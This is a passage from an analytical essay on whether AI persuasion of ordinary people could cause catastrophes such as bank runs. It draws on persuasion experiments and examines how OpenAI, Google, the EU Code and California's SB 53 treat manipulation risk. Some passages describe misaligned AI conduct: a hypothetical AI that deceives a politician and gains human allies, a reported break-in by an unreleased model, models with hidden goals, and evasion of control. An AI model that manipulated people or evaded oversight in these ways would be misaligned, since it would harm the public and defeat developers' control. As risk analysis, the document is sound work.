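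The tie is not very reassuring, because a system that only equaled champion debaters could talk to a million people in one afternoon. There are few champion debaters, and each can talk to only a few people at a time.

The effects faded, however. Among the people who answered again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This matters a great deal for an election a year away or a parent who has to refuse a vaccine repeatedly, but very little for a bank run, where people need to stay persuaded only until they have moved their money.

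### Signing, giving and investing

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI can get people to act. It describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a chatbot tried to get each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to open another page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

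Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few comparisons, a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. But supplying facts about the issue, which is very good at changing opinions, had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the chatbot mix all the strategies had the largest, at 23.7. The other strategies, including asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act, fell in between.

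The chatbot changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but the additional signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A persuader who wants a bank run would therefore do better to look for savers who are already nervous than to argue with those who trust their bank. Radio in Rwanda likewise had its largest effect on the militias, who were already inclined to act.

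In their fourth experiment with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence, about three times as much. But £1 that someone has just received is easy to give away. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had any detectable effect on what they gave.

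Neither experiment asked people to do something that was bad for them. The experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) came closer. Each investor first decided how much to put into a savings plan, then chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary index. One fund charged more for each purchase and the other took a larger cut at the end. For any given amount, one fund would pay out more whatever the market did. Without advice, 64 per cent of investors chose the better fund. The share was 87 per cent when a chatbot promoted that fund and 34 per cent when it promoted the worse one.

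So the chatbot led about 30 in every 100 people into a mistake they would not otherwise have made. Telling investors that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no measurable difference. Human advisers who earned a commission for promoting the worse fund were less successful, and 49 per cent of their clients still chose the better one. In a smaller further test, some of the humans were financial advisers by profession, and they came closer to the chatbot's success rate but did not match it.

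However, the worse fund was only slightly worse for many investors, and the difference was not obvious. Someone who put in 45 of the 100 units available each period would have lost about 3 per cent of the final value by choosing the worse fund. To notice this, she would have had to compare a purchase fee with a withdrawal fee. The result therefore shows that people will act against their interest when they can't easily see that they are doing so, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would accept a loss they could see.

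Ordinary acts differ in this respect. A striker knows he is losing pay, while a saver who joins a bank run thinks she is protecting herself, and may be right if others are running too. The fund experiment is therefore better evidence about bank runs, panic selling and vaccine refusal than about strikes.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested acts in more settings, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India making choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one option, and others read cards that favored one option. After each choice, the researchers gave participants two chances to act on it, such as signing a petition or putting their own bonus money at risk. The conversations had a greater effect than the cards on only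 two of the six measures across the three topics: willingness to sign a petition, and staking money on an investment. On supplements, talking with the model made people no more likely to act.

In some conversations, Akbulut and colleagues also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the policy discussions, 30 per cent of its replies contained such a tactic, compared with 9 per cent when it had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Yet the outcomes were usually about the same under both sets of instructions, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less success. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. An experiment on petitions in Britain is therefore uncertain evidence about how savers would act in Mumbai, or even in Britain.

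### What gets in the way outside the laboratory

All of these people were taking part in a paid study. To see what happens outside such a study, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot. Even when they offered $1 for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, less than 1 per cent, wrote at least two messages. Each conversation used only about five cents of computing, so nearly all the expense was in getting someone to start one.

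Chen and colleagues also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement. The median estimate was 14 per cent, with answers from 1 to 60 per cent. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models, which moved opinions more than campaign advertisements did. Even so, a more persuasive message has no effect on people who scroll past it.

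People outside a study also hear opposing views. A participant in an experiment talks with one chatbot and answers the question right afterwards, but a saver who reads that her bank is failing can ask her brother, see the bank's denial or ask a different chatbot. In a fast bank run she may not have time to do any of this, which is one reason speed helps the persuader.

Distrust protects people less reliably. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics among people who thought it politically biased. Yet Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot persuaded people equally well whether it called itself an AI or a human, and the investors in the fund experiment followed the advice of a chatbot whose owner stood to profit. Perhaps people discount what a chatbot says when they regard it as a political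 opponent, but not when it seems to be helping them with a calculation.

The people in the experiments also had little to lose by acting. A signature takes a minute, while a striker can lose a week's wages and a rioter can go to prison. No experiment shows how quickly the response falls as people have more to lose. Savers who withdraw a deposit have relatively little to lose, since they still have their money afterwards.

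Finally, a large campaign is hard to hide. If a million people receive a false warning, some of them will post screenshots, and the company that runs the model can search its records. Many platforms also make it difficult to open thousands of accounts. A persuader can stay out of the company's records by running a model on his own computers, and a small model may be enough. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters write several replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made the small model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. But the persuader would still have to deliver the messages, and detection is a bigger problem for a campaign that needs months than for one that needs a day.

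### The case that mass persuasion mostly fails

Some researchers think that, in addition to these obstacles, people are hard to fool. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that if humans had believed whatever others told them, liars would have exploited them until they stopped listening to anyone. He concludes that people evolved to check what they hear against what they already believe, and to consider the speaker's competence and motives. In his view, propaganda mostly works on people who already agree with it, which fits the evidence on Nazi radio.

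Mercier also argues that people rarely act on the false stories they do accept. In 2016 many Americans told pollsters they believed a story about a child-abuse ring in a Washington pizzeria. Anyone who really thought children were being held in a basement would surely call the police or go there. One man went there with a rifle, but almost all the others did nothing or at most left the restaurant a bad review.

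In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier made a similar argument about AI. They wrote that generative AI can produce more misinformation, but there was already far more than anyone could read, and only a small group of people, who go looking for it, consumes much of it. AI can make false stories more polished, but simple ones already satisfy that group. It can also tailor stories to the reader, but there was little evidence that tailoring works. Research on political campaigns also suggests that persuasion is difficult. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American general elections, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero.

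The experiments of 2025 and 2026 support the sceptics on several points. Tailoring added very little, most of the effect on opinions faded, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who were already sympathetic. Getting people's attention was as hard as Simon and his colleagues would have expected.

But the sceptics' argument explains less well what happened once people did start talking. AI persuaded better than every group of humans who competed with it, so existing methods could clearly be improved. People also did things they would not otherwise have done, including giving away money. Participants failed to notice which claims were false, which is the hardest finding for Mercier to explain. He could reply that checking a claim about British policy isn't worth the trouble to someone who has nothing to lose by being wrong. That is plausible, but the investors in the fund experiment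 had a little money at stake, and most of them still followed the bad advice.

Mercier's pizzeria example is also unusual because storming a building is dangerous and helps only strangers. Moving savings out of a bank that might be failing is safe and helps the saver herself, so she doesn't have to be very sure that the bank is in trouble. Even someone careful about what she believes can sensibly join a bank run if she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the story is true and the transfer takes five minutes.

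### One model in many conversations

Getting attention is much easier for an assistant that people already use. More than a billion people use AI, and hundreds of millions talk with a general-purpose chatbot every week, so nobody has to buy advertisements to reach them. Greubel and colleagues cite a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54 per cent had used AI to get information about investments, and 43 per cent said they would use it when deciding where to invest. These people ask for the advice, unlike people who receive an unsolicited message.

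An assistant's audience for any particular message is still much smaller than its number of users. Few users ask about their bank on a given day, and people would quickly notice if the assistant raised the subject when asked for a recipe. An outside persuader would also need to change the model's behavior, for example by planting false stories in the news sources it searches. The company that trains the model would not have this difficulty, nor would a model that had acquired a hidden goal of its own.

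A mistake also has different effects when so many people use the same model. Imagine 1,000 human financial advisers with 10,000 clients each. Every day, each adviser has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly telling all his clients that a certain bank is about to fail. On average, one adviser a day makes this mistake and misleads 10,000 people. If 2 per cent of them act, the bank loses 200 customers and survives.

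If a single AI system advised the same ten million clients and made the same mistake equally often, it would mislead nobody on 999 days out of 1,000 and all ten million on the remaining day. If 2 per cent of them acted on that day, 200,000 customers would leave at once. The average number of people misled per day is the same as with the human advisers, but a bank's buffer has to cope with the worst day, and the human advisers' mistakes almost never fall on the same day.

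Real assistants are less uniform than this. They give different answers to differently worded questions, and several companies compete, so some users would hear that the bank is fine. Still, the chatbot's advice in the fund experiment varied less than the human advice. But a company that discovers an error can correct it for everyone within hours, which nobody could do with 1,000 advisers.

A single AI system can also learn faster than a human canvasser. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system never tires and could adjust its messages using what it has learned from everyone it has talked with. A canvasser needs years to have 10,000 conversations, while a popular assistant has far more than that every minute. Such a system could discover which wording makes nervous savers act and use it with everyone within hours.

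### What response rates does the evidence support?

The calculation for ordinary acts depends on the extra share of people who act because of the message. In the petition experiments, which tested an easy act straight after a conversation people were paid to have, this share was 13 to 20 per cent. That is probably close to the upper limit for one conversation with current models, unless people can't see that the act is bad for them, as in the fund experiment.

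The share must be lower in ordinary life. The experts' estimates of how much of an effect survives outside a survey were about videos and opinions, so they are only a rough guide to conversations and actions. If we apply their middle estimate to the petition results, the share is 2 to 3 per cent of the people who actually have the conversation. Their lowest estimate gives 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and their highest gives 8 to 12 per cent.

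If the persuader has to find people through advertisements, most of them never start a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement on Meta, 73 had a conversation. Even at the full rate from the petition experiments, about 9 to 14 of those 73 would have signed, less than 0.2 per cent of those who saw the advertisement.

No one has measured how often AI systems can persuade people to take actions with serious and visible consequences, such as joining a long strike or attacking a neighbor, so any figure for such actions is a guess. The rate could be close to zero for most people and much higher for a few who already wanted to act.

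The range of response rates for easy acts is wide enough to change the outcome. Suppose an assistant persuasively warns a million depositors at the earlier example's bank, which can raise $400 million, and each depositor who acts withdraws $10,000. At a response rate of 0.1 per cent, they withdraw $10 million, and the bank survives unless each of them leads, on average, about 40 people to withdraw, counting himself. At 2 per cent, they withdraw $200 million, and an average of just over two people is enough to close the bank. At 12 per cent, they withdraw $1.2 billion, and the bank closes even if nobody follows them.

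## Is the ability to move many people itself a special means?

The depositors in that example need only their own savings, but the assistant that warns them has the attention of a million depositors, which most people lack. A defender of the special-means claim can therefore say that the case does involve a special means, held by the persuader.

Whether this rescues the claim depends on what a counterexample has to look like. On the strictest reading, a case counts only if it meets four conditions:

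1. The harm exceeds the threshold that the safety case sets.
2. The people who cause it perform only ordinary acts.
3. They act because someone or something persuaded them.
4. Nobody anywhere in the chain uses special means, including the persuader and any officials or soldiers who act later.

Few historical cases meet all four conditions. The crush on the Baghdad bridge comes closest, if the threshold is 100 deaths. The Bank of Saga survived, so it fails the first condition. Silicon Valley Bank fails the second because of its huge corporate accounts, and Rwanda fails the fourth because of its army and militias. Refusals of the COVID-19 vaccine probably meet the first three at a threshold of 1,000 deaths, but they may not meet the fourth, because much of the news that discouraged vaccination came from publishers with very large audiences.

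### Reach, timing and coordination

It seems reasonable to call reach a special means, since the owner of a television station has privileged access to people's attention. Picking the day when a bank is short of cash takes some expertise, and getting strangers to act within the same few hours takes organization. The Japanese schoolgirls whose joke about their local bank started a run had none of these advantages, but they weren't trying to start one. Nearly all rumours die out, and most people lack the ability to start a run on purpose.

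Even so, this defense requires giving up premise 3, which says that people without special means can't cause a catastrophe, however many of them act. If a persuader with enormous reach gets a million such people to cause one, the premise is false, because they still lack special means themselves. The defense supports only the weaker claim that someone in the chain must have special means. That may be true, but a developer relying on it couldn't just test whether the system can explain bioweapons or manipulate a general. The developer would also have to show that the system lacks reach, timing and coordination.

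An inability argument can hardly show that a model can't reach many people, because Clymer and colleagues require such an argument to hold in any realistic setting. Reach depends on how a model is deployed rather than on its skill. The same model has almost none on a researcher's laptop and a great deal as an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that great persuasive skill doesn't bring unlimited reach, because online platforms check who their users are and will probably check more strictly as AI improves. But a developer who relies on these checks is arguing that other companies' defenses will hold, not that the system is too weak.

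A system's refusal to persuade isn't evidence that it can't, either. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The refusals are good news, but they support a trustworthiness argument rather than an inability argument. Models may also not refuse requests that could contribute to a bank run, because a request for a worried message about a bank's accounts doesn't look extreme.

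### Systems that were already fragile

When a rumour sets off a bank run or a video sets off a riot, the historical cause is often bad loans or years of anger, and the message is only a trigger. A strong bank usually survives a rumour, and contented people don't riot over a video. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People* argues that the fake video of Indonesia's finance minister spread because it fitted what people already believed about the country's elites. University professors shared it, and the outrage continued after she denied it. The researchers had been finding the same divisions in online hate speech since September 2023.

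But a safety case is about the world the developer releases the system into, including its weak banks and its cities where people are angry. If a heater sets fire to houses with old wiring, and many houses have old wiring, the manufacturer can't blame the wiring and call the heater safe.

Fragility affects how much harm a message adds. Suppose a market collapse would cost $20 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of happening this year without any persuader. A campaign that raises the chance to 50 per cent adds 40 percentage points, or $8 billion of expected damage. If the chance were already 95 per cent, the campaign could add at most 5 points, or $1 billion. So the argument that the message was only a trigger is strong when the collapse was about to happen anyway, but weak when the target is, for example, a solvent bank with thin reserves that might have stayed open for decades.

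### Harm that is too small or soon reversed

Some of the harms in earlier sections were small or temporary. Share prices recovered within minutes of the false report about the White House, and Britain's petrol queues disappeared within weeks. Other harms were severe or long-lasting. People died in Baghdad, and Northern Ireland went 25 years without another power-sharing administration. This objection has to be settled case by case, by comparing an estimate of the damage with a stated threshold.

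A threshold for single incidents, like the one Barrett and colleagues use, can also miss a persuader who causes many small incidents. The mob attacks in India killed about one person for every two attacks. None was a catastrophe, but about 2,100 such attacks would kill 1,000 people. An AI system that could reliably set them off in one village after another could kill that many people without a large massacre.

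A harm below the catastrophic level can still be unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues recommend a scale like the one used in aviation, where the acceptable probability of a harm falls as its severity rises. The range of AI risks they mention starts at 10 to 100 deaths and ends with humanity losing all power over its future. A riot that kills 50 people is within that range, though a developer could accept a higher probability of causing one than of causing a catastrophe.

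### What AI adds to ordinary persuasion

People spread false rumours long before AI existed. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that generative AI gives those who spread disinformation "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that traditional sources of influence had mattered much more than AI in the 2024 elections. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, one reason they give is that it is hard to reach the people one wants to persuade.

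Cheaper persuasion matters more if cost was the obstacle. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot could win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a campaign video. The difference depends heavily on their assumption that the video would keep only 1 per cent of the effect it had in their survey, the lowest of their experts' guesses, while the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the experts' middle guess of 14 per cent, the video would win a vote for about $7, making it cheaper than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues also calculated that advertising the chatbot to 130 million American adults would yield only about 57,000 votes. For a campaign that has to buy people's attention, AI seems to have added little in 2025.

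The comparison changes when AI replaces human canvassers, because AI can hold many conversations at once and at a much lower cost. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, and a typical conversation in their donation experiment lasted ten minutes, so each cost about £23. Even at a tenth of that pay, a million conversations would cost more than £2 million. A rich persuader could afford that, but would need more than 20,000 canvassers working eight hours each to hold them all in one day. Chen and colleagues report a computing cost of five cents per conversation, so a chatbot could hold a million for $50,000. AI therefore adds most when people have to act at nearly the same time and are already talking with the system, and much less when a persuader has months and must first get people to listen.

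### Persuading strangers, users and leaders

Karnofsky, who had included persuasion among his tripwire capabilities in 2024, was more sceptical in an interview recorded in July 2025, when he worked at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says he would expect a million more experts to bring much faster progress in science, but "not very much" in persuasion. He argues that political campaigns spend enormous sums trying to change votes and have found little that works better than stressing issues on which voters already agree with the candidate. He thinks many experiments find large effects because they ask about things people haven't thought about and won't act on, and that changing what people do is much harder.

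Karnofsky doesn't rule out that AI could become much more persuasive. He expects tests like those of Joshua Kalla, one of Chen's co-authors, to give an early warning. Some of that warning may have arrived, since the chatbots of early 2025 only matched campaign advertisements at changing opinions, and newer models do better than the advertisements. AI also raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, so skill can affect behavior when only £1 is at stake. But most of these effects faded within months, and Karnofsky may still be right about elections.

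Karnofsky's argument is less reassuring about bank runs. The simple method he says works may be enough to move savers who are already nervous, and others may follow without hearing the message. His comparison with a million more experts covers how well each person can be persuaded, but not what happens when people copy each other.

Karnofsky makes an exception for AI companions, which worry him because an AI system could use such relationships to gain human allies. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, raises a similar concern and rejects the picture of AI as a pushy salesman. In its main example, an AI system that has long given a politician excellent advice falsely tells him that an old adviser is undermining him. A think-tank report and emails from constituents seem to confirm this, but the AI has influenced those too. The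 politician has little reason to doubt this claim more than the AI's many earlier claims that were surprising but turned out to be true.

The essay says that even systems better than humans at every remote job would be unlikely to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares future superhuman systems to an adult who talks a child into something that is bad for the child. It also notes that in a strict hierarchy an AI would only need to influence the leaders, because the people below them follow orders.

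Politicians and dictators have special means, so these examples don't count against premise 3. Crowds have a smaller part in both works. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions that persuasion through social media could change public opinion and so elections, while the constituents in the essay put pressure on the politician. But the essay's reasoning also applies to ordinary users. An assistant that has given a family good financial advice for two years doesn't need eloquence to convince them that their bank is unsafe. Even if Karnofsky is right that AI is bad at persuading strangers, this family would still move its money.

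### Would it have happened without the AI?

Suppose people act after talking with an AI system, and a catastrophe follows. Clymer and colleagues say the system caused the catastrophe if it would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement.

Suppose an AI system had written and sent the email about the Bank of Saga, and the bank had failed with losses above the threshold. The AI would count as the cause, because the bank was sound and a run that Christmas would have been unlikely without the email. If the woman had written the email herself and used AI only to correct her grammar, the AI would not count as the cause, because she would presumably have sent the email anyway.

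The result would be different for Silicon Valley Bank. Once the bank had announced its losses, a run was likely with or without AI, so a system that frightened the first depositors into leaving would not count as the cause. This makes the test awkward, because a persuader who picks the weakest banks is more likely to succeed but less likely to count as the cause.

The Indonesian unrest of August 2025 killed too few people to be a catastrophe, but it shows how the test would apply to a riot. The protests had other causes, so they would probably have happened without the fake video. It is harder to say whether looters would have spared the finance minister's house without it. Asia News Network's *Angry mobs ransack, loot Indonesian officials' homes as unrest escalates* reports that she had also angered people with real remarks questioning whether the state budget alone should pay teachers'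 salaries.

Even the direct involvement of AI is uncertain. Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025) reports that the minister called the video a deepfake but said it was spliced together from clips of a real speech, which ordinary editing software can do. Republika (2025) reports that people had already targeted the home of Uya Kuya, a member of parliament. An old clip of him dancing, with a false caption, was used against him, which is a cruder trick. On this evidence, AI didn't cause the unrest, and it probably didn't cause the looting of the minister's house.

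The test can also miss harm that AI adds to a catastrophe already under way. By this standard the radio station RTLM didn't cause the genocide in Rwanda, even if it drew in 51,000 participants. For persuasion it would be better to ask whether the *additional* harm exceeds the threshold. A similar problem arises if two companies' assistants give the same false warning and either warning would have been enough to start a run. Neither assistant counts as the cause, because the run was likely even without its warning.

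### When free adults take the last step

Some people will object that adults are responsible for what they choose to do, whoever persuaded them. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the chain of causation, so we don't trace the harm to someone who acted earlier. This is partly right. If a union organizer persuades workers to strike, the workers are making their own decision, and it would be insulting to treat them as her puppets.

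People in a panic often aren't well informed, though, and may have no time to deliberate. At a Christmas party for striking miners' families in Calumet, Michigan, in 1913, someone reportedly shouted "fire" when there was none. Seventy-three people, most of them children, died in the crush on the stairs. Hardly anyone would blame the people who ran instead of the person who shouted. A saver who withdraws her money because of an invented story has more time to think, but she too acts on false information. Since people so rarely notice false claims, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on its audience than on those who build and deploy it.

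If AI could outwit adults as easily as adults outwit children, one might doubt that the adults' choices were free. Current systems are far from that. They beat elite debaters by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and people don't generally think that talking with a champion debater takes away a person's freedom to choose.

Even when a persuader is to blame, the people who act can be too. A rioter who sets fire to an occupied hotel is guilty even if a false story enraged him, and whoever incited him can also be guilty. In other cases, nobody may be to blame. If an AI system truthfully tells depositors that their bank is insolvent, it isn't obvious that the system's developer or the depositors have done anything wrong, even if the run costs billions.

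A safety case, however, has to estimate whether releasing the system would lead to a catastrophe, regardless of who deserves the blame. Clymer and colleagues explicitly include catastrophes caused by human misuse. A terrorist who follows a chatbot's instructions for making a bioweapon also chooses freely and with full knowledge. If free choice were a reason to leave persuaded savers and voters out of a safety case, it would be a reason to leave out the terrorist too.

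## What would a safety case have to show, and do current rules ask for it?

A developer who accepts that persuaded savers and voters belong in a safety case has to decide what to measure, with little help from existing rules. Some rules leave out persuasion of the public, and most of the others don't specify how persuasive a system must be to count as dangerous.

### OpenAI removes persuasion and partly restores it

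OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. The first version, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous action by the model (OpenAI, 2023). A model counted as high-risk if it could persuade as well as the people best at changing opinion across a country, and OpenAI could not release it until safeguards had lowered the rating. A model counted as critical if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest. When OpenAI rated GPT-4o in 2024, persuasion was the only category where the model scored above low.

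The critical level was much higher than a bank run requires. A persuader who wants a run needs to persuade only a small share of depositors, who can believe they are protecting themselves.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals only with severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI now tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria:

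1. *Plausible*: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm could reach the level above.
4. *Net new*: nobody could have done it with the tools of 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with the same kind of perpetrator.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

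OpenAI says persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but doesn't say which criteria they fail. Severity is the most likely one. The insurance fund lost about $20 billion on Silicon Valley Bank, far below the hundreds of billions that would count as severe, and only a banking panic or a market collapse would come close. But persuasion could meet the severity criterion through deaths, since it may well have accounted for thousands of the deaths among unvaccinated Americans.

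The other criteria give OpenAI less support. It had been measuring persuasion for more than a year. Rumours started bank runs long before 2021, but the fourth criterion also covers scale and cost, and nobody could then have held a million persuasive conversations in a day for $50,000. A run that closes a bank by the next morning would meet the fifth criterion, though a slow change in public opinion probably would not.

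OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need solutions at the level of society. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle them through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. It also supports technical standards and state laws for tracing the origin of AI-made content. Most of these measures concern politics or forged media and would not cover a plain text message about a bank's bad loans, though OpenAI's investigators might still catch someone who sent thousands of them.

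The change drew criticism, some of it reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). One critic told Fortune that downgrading deception was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. A safety researcher from outside the company defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, that its risk is less clearly defined than the risk of a model helping with a biological weapon, and that terms of service are a reasonable way to deal with it.

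In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that much of the response has to come from society but didn't think this excused OpenAI. He wanted OpenAI to restore persuasion at least as a research category, the framework's second tier, which covers risks that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track.

One kind of persuasion did stay in that second tier. OpenAI's research category for long-range autonomy covers a model that carries out something like a cyberattack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". So the framework still covers a model that persuades an employee to reveal a password during a cyberattack, but not one that persuades a million savers to pull their money from a bank. This is close to the division that the special-means claim would support.

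OpenAI addressed persuasion again in 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet its legal duties. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behavior, including influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It also sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework does, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

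OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control) and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach there "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, so it has nothing comparable to review for manipulation.

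Monitoring has an advantage over testing, because only the company's own records can show that the same warning is going out to thousands of users. But it has to be faster than the harm. OpenAI has shown that fast monitoring is possible for other dangers. After one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI began using a system that aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of concerning activity and requires about 20 per cent more computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. An alarm within half an hour would be fast enough to stop most of a bank run, if the system could recognise the signs of one and somebody had the authority to act on it.

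OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but its reasons were the break-in and signs that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its first guidelines cover the safety of training runs, not the effects of a released model on the public.

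### Google's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, so that additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. Google must then write a safety case before it releases the model widely.

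Google's rule on manipulation comes much closer to what a safety case about ordinary acts would need, because it includes behavior and doesn't require the people who act to have weapons or passwords. But Google gives no number of deaths or dollars for "severe", so an outsider can't check whether a bank run that cost $3 billion would count. In April 2026 Google added a lower warning level for weapons, which covers harm that is significant but not severe. It added no such level for manipulation. It also treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model against others. If a model began persuading people without anyone directing it to, it would come under Google's rules on misalignment, which focus on stealth and AI research.

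The change in behavior also has to happen during interactions with the model. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the threshold as covering direct conversations between humans and AI. In a bank run, most people who withdraw may never have talked with the model, because they are copying people who did. Google could count the damage these people do as part of the expected harm, but testing conversations alone won't show how many of them there will be.

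Google recommends only moderate security for the weights of a model that reaches this threshold, partly because, it says, harm from manipulation develops more slowly than other kinds and society can defend itself. That may be true of elections and vaccine refusal, but it is hard to reconcile with the run on Silicon Valley Bank, which lost a quarter of its deposits in a day.

Google has applied the threshold to Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model manipulated people more effectively than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it didn't reach the level at which Google raises an alert. Google chose which high-risk areas to study by asking its own experts where severe harm was most likely. The result is somewhat reassuring. It matters more for this model than for most because Kowal and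 colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, and the developer of a model that won't refuse has to rely on the model being unable to cause severe harm or on safeguards around it.

However, comparing a model with earlier ones gives only weak reassurance. If each new model is only slightly more persuasive than the last, none will show a significant improvement, even when the latest is far more persuasive than the first. A fixed threshold, such as a number of people who act, would avoid this problem.

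### What the laws count as a catastrophe

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the broadest of the rules. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as Google and OpenAI have. Every signatory has to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which covers distorting people's behavior or beliefs by targeting either large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That includes both the crowd of savers and the single minister. A campaign of false warnings about a bank would plausibly qualify, although the Code's examples concern democracy and fundamental rights.

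The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or euros, but it requires signatories to define measurable capability tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's governance framework, which the company presents as a public summary of what it does under the Code, has no such tiers for manipulation. The full version for regulators may contain them, but OpenAI's statement that its approach is still at an early stage suggests that it doesn't.

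California's law is narrower. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. A catastrophe under the act is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model also has to contribute to it in one of three ways:

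- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write 10,000 false warnings about a bank, and the resulting run destroys $2 billion of property. The damage is large enough, but the run doesn't count under the act because no weapon or cyberattack was involved, the model didn't escape anyone's control, and savers who move their money to another bank haven't been robbed. The same run would count if the model had evaded its developer's control and started it by itself. It would also count if a model, without human oversight, tricked savers into sending it $2 billion, because the act treats theft by false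 pretenses as theft.

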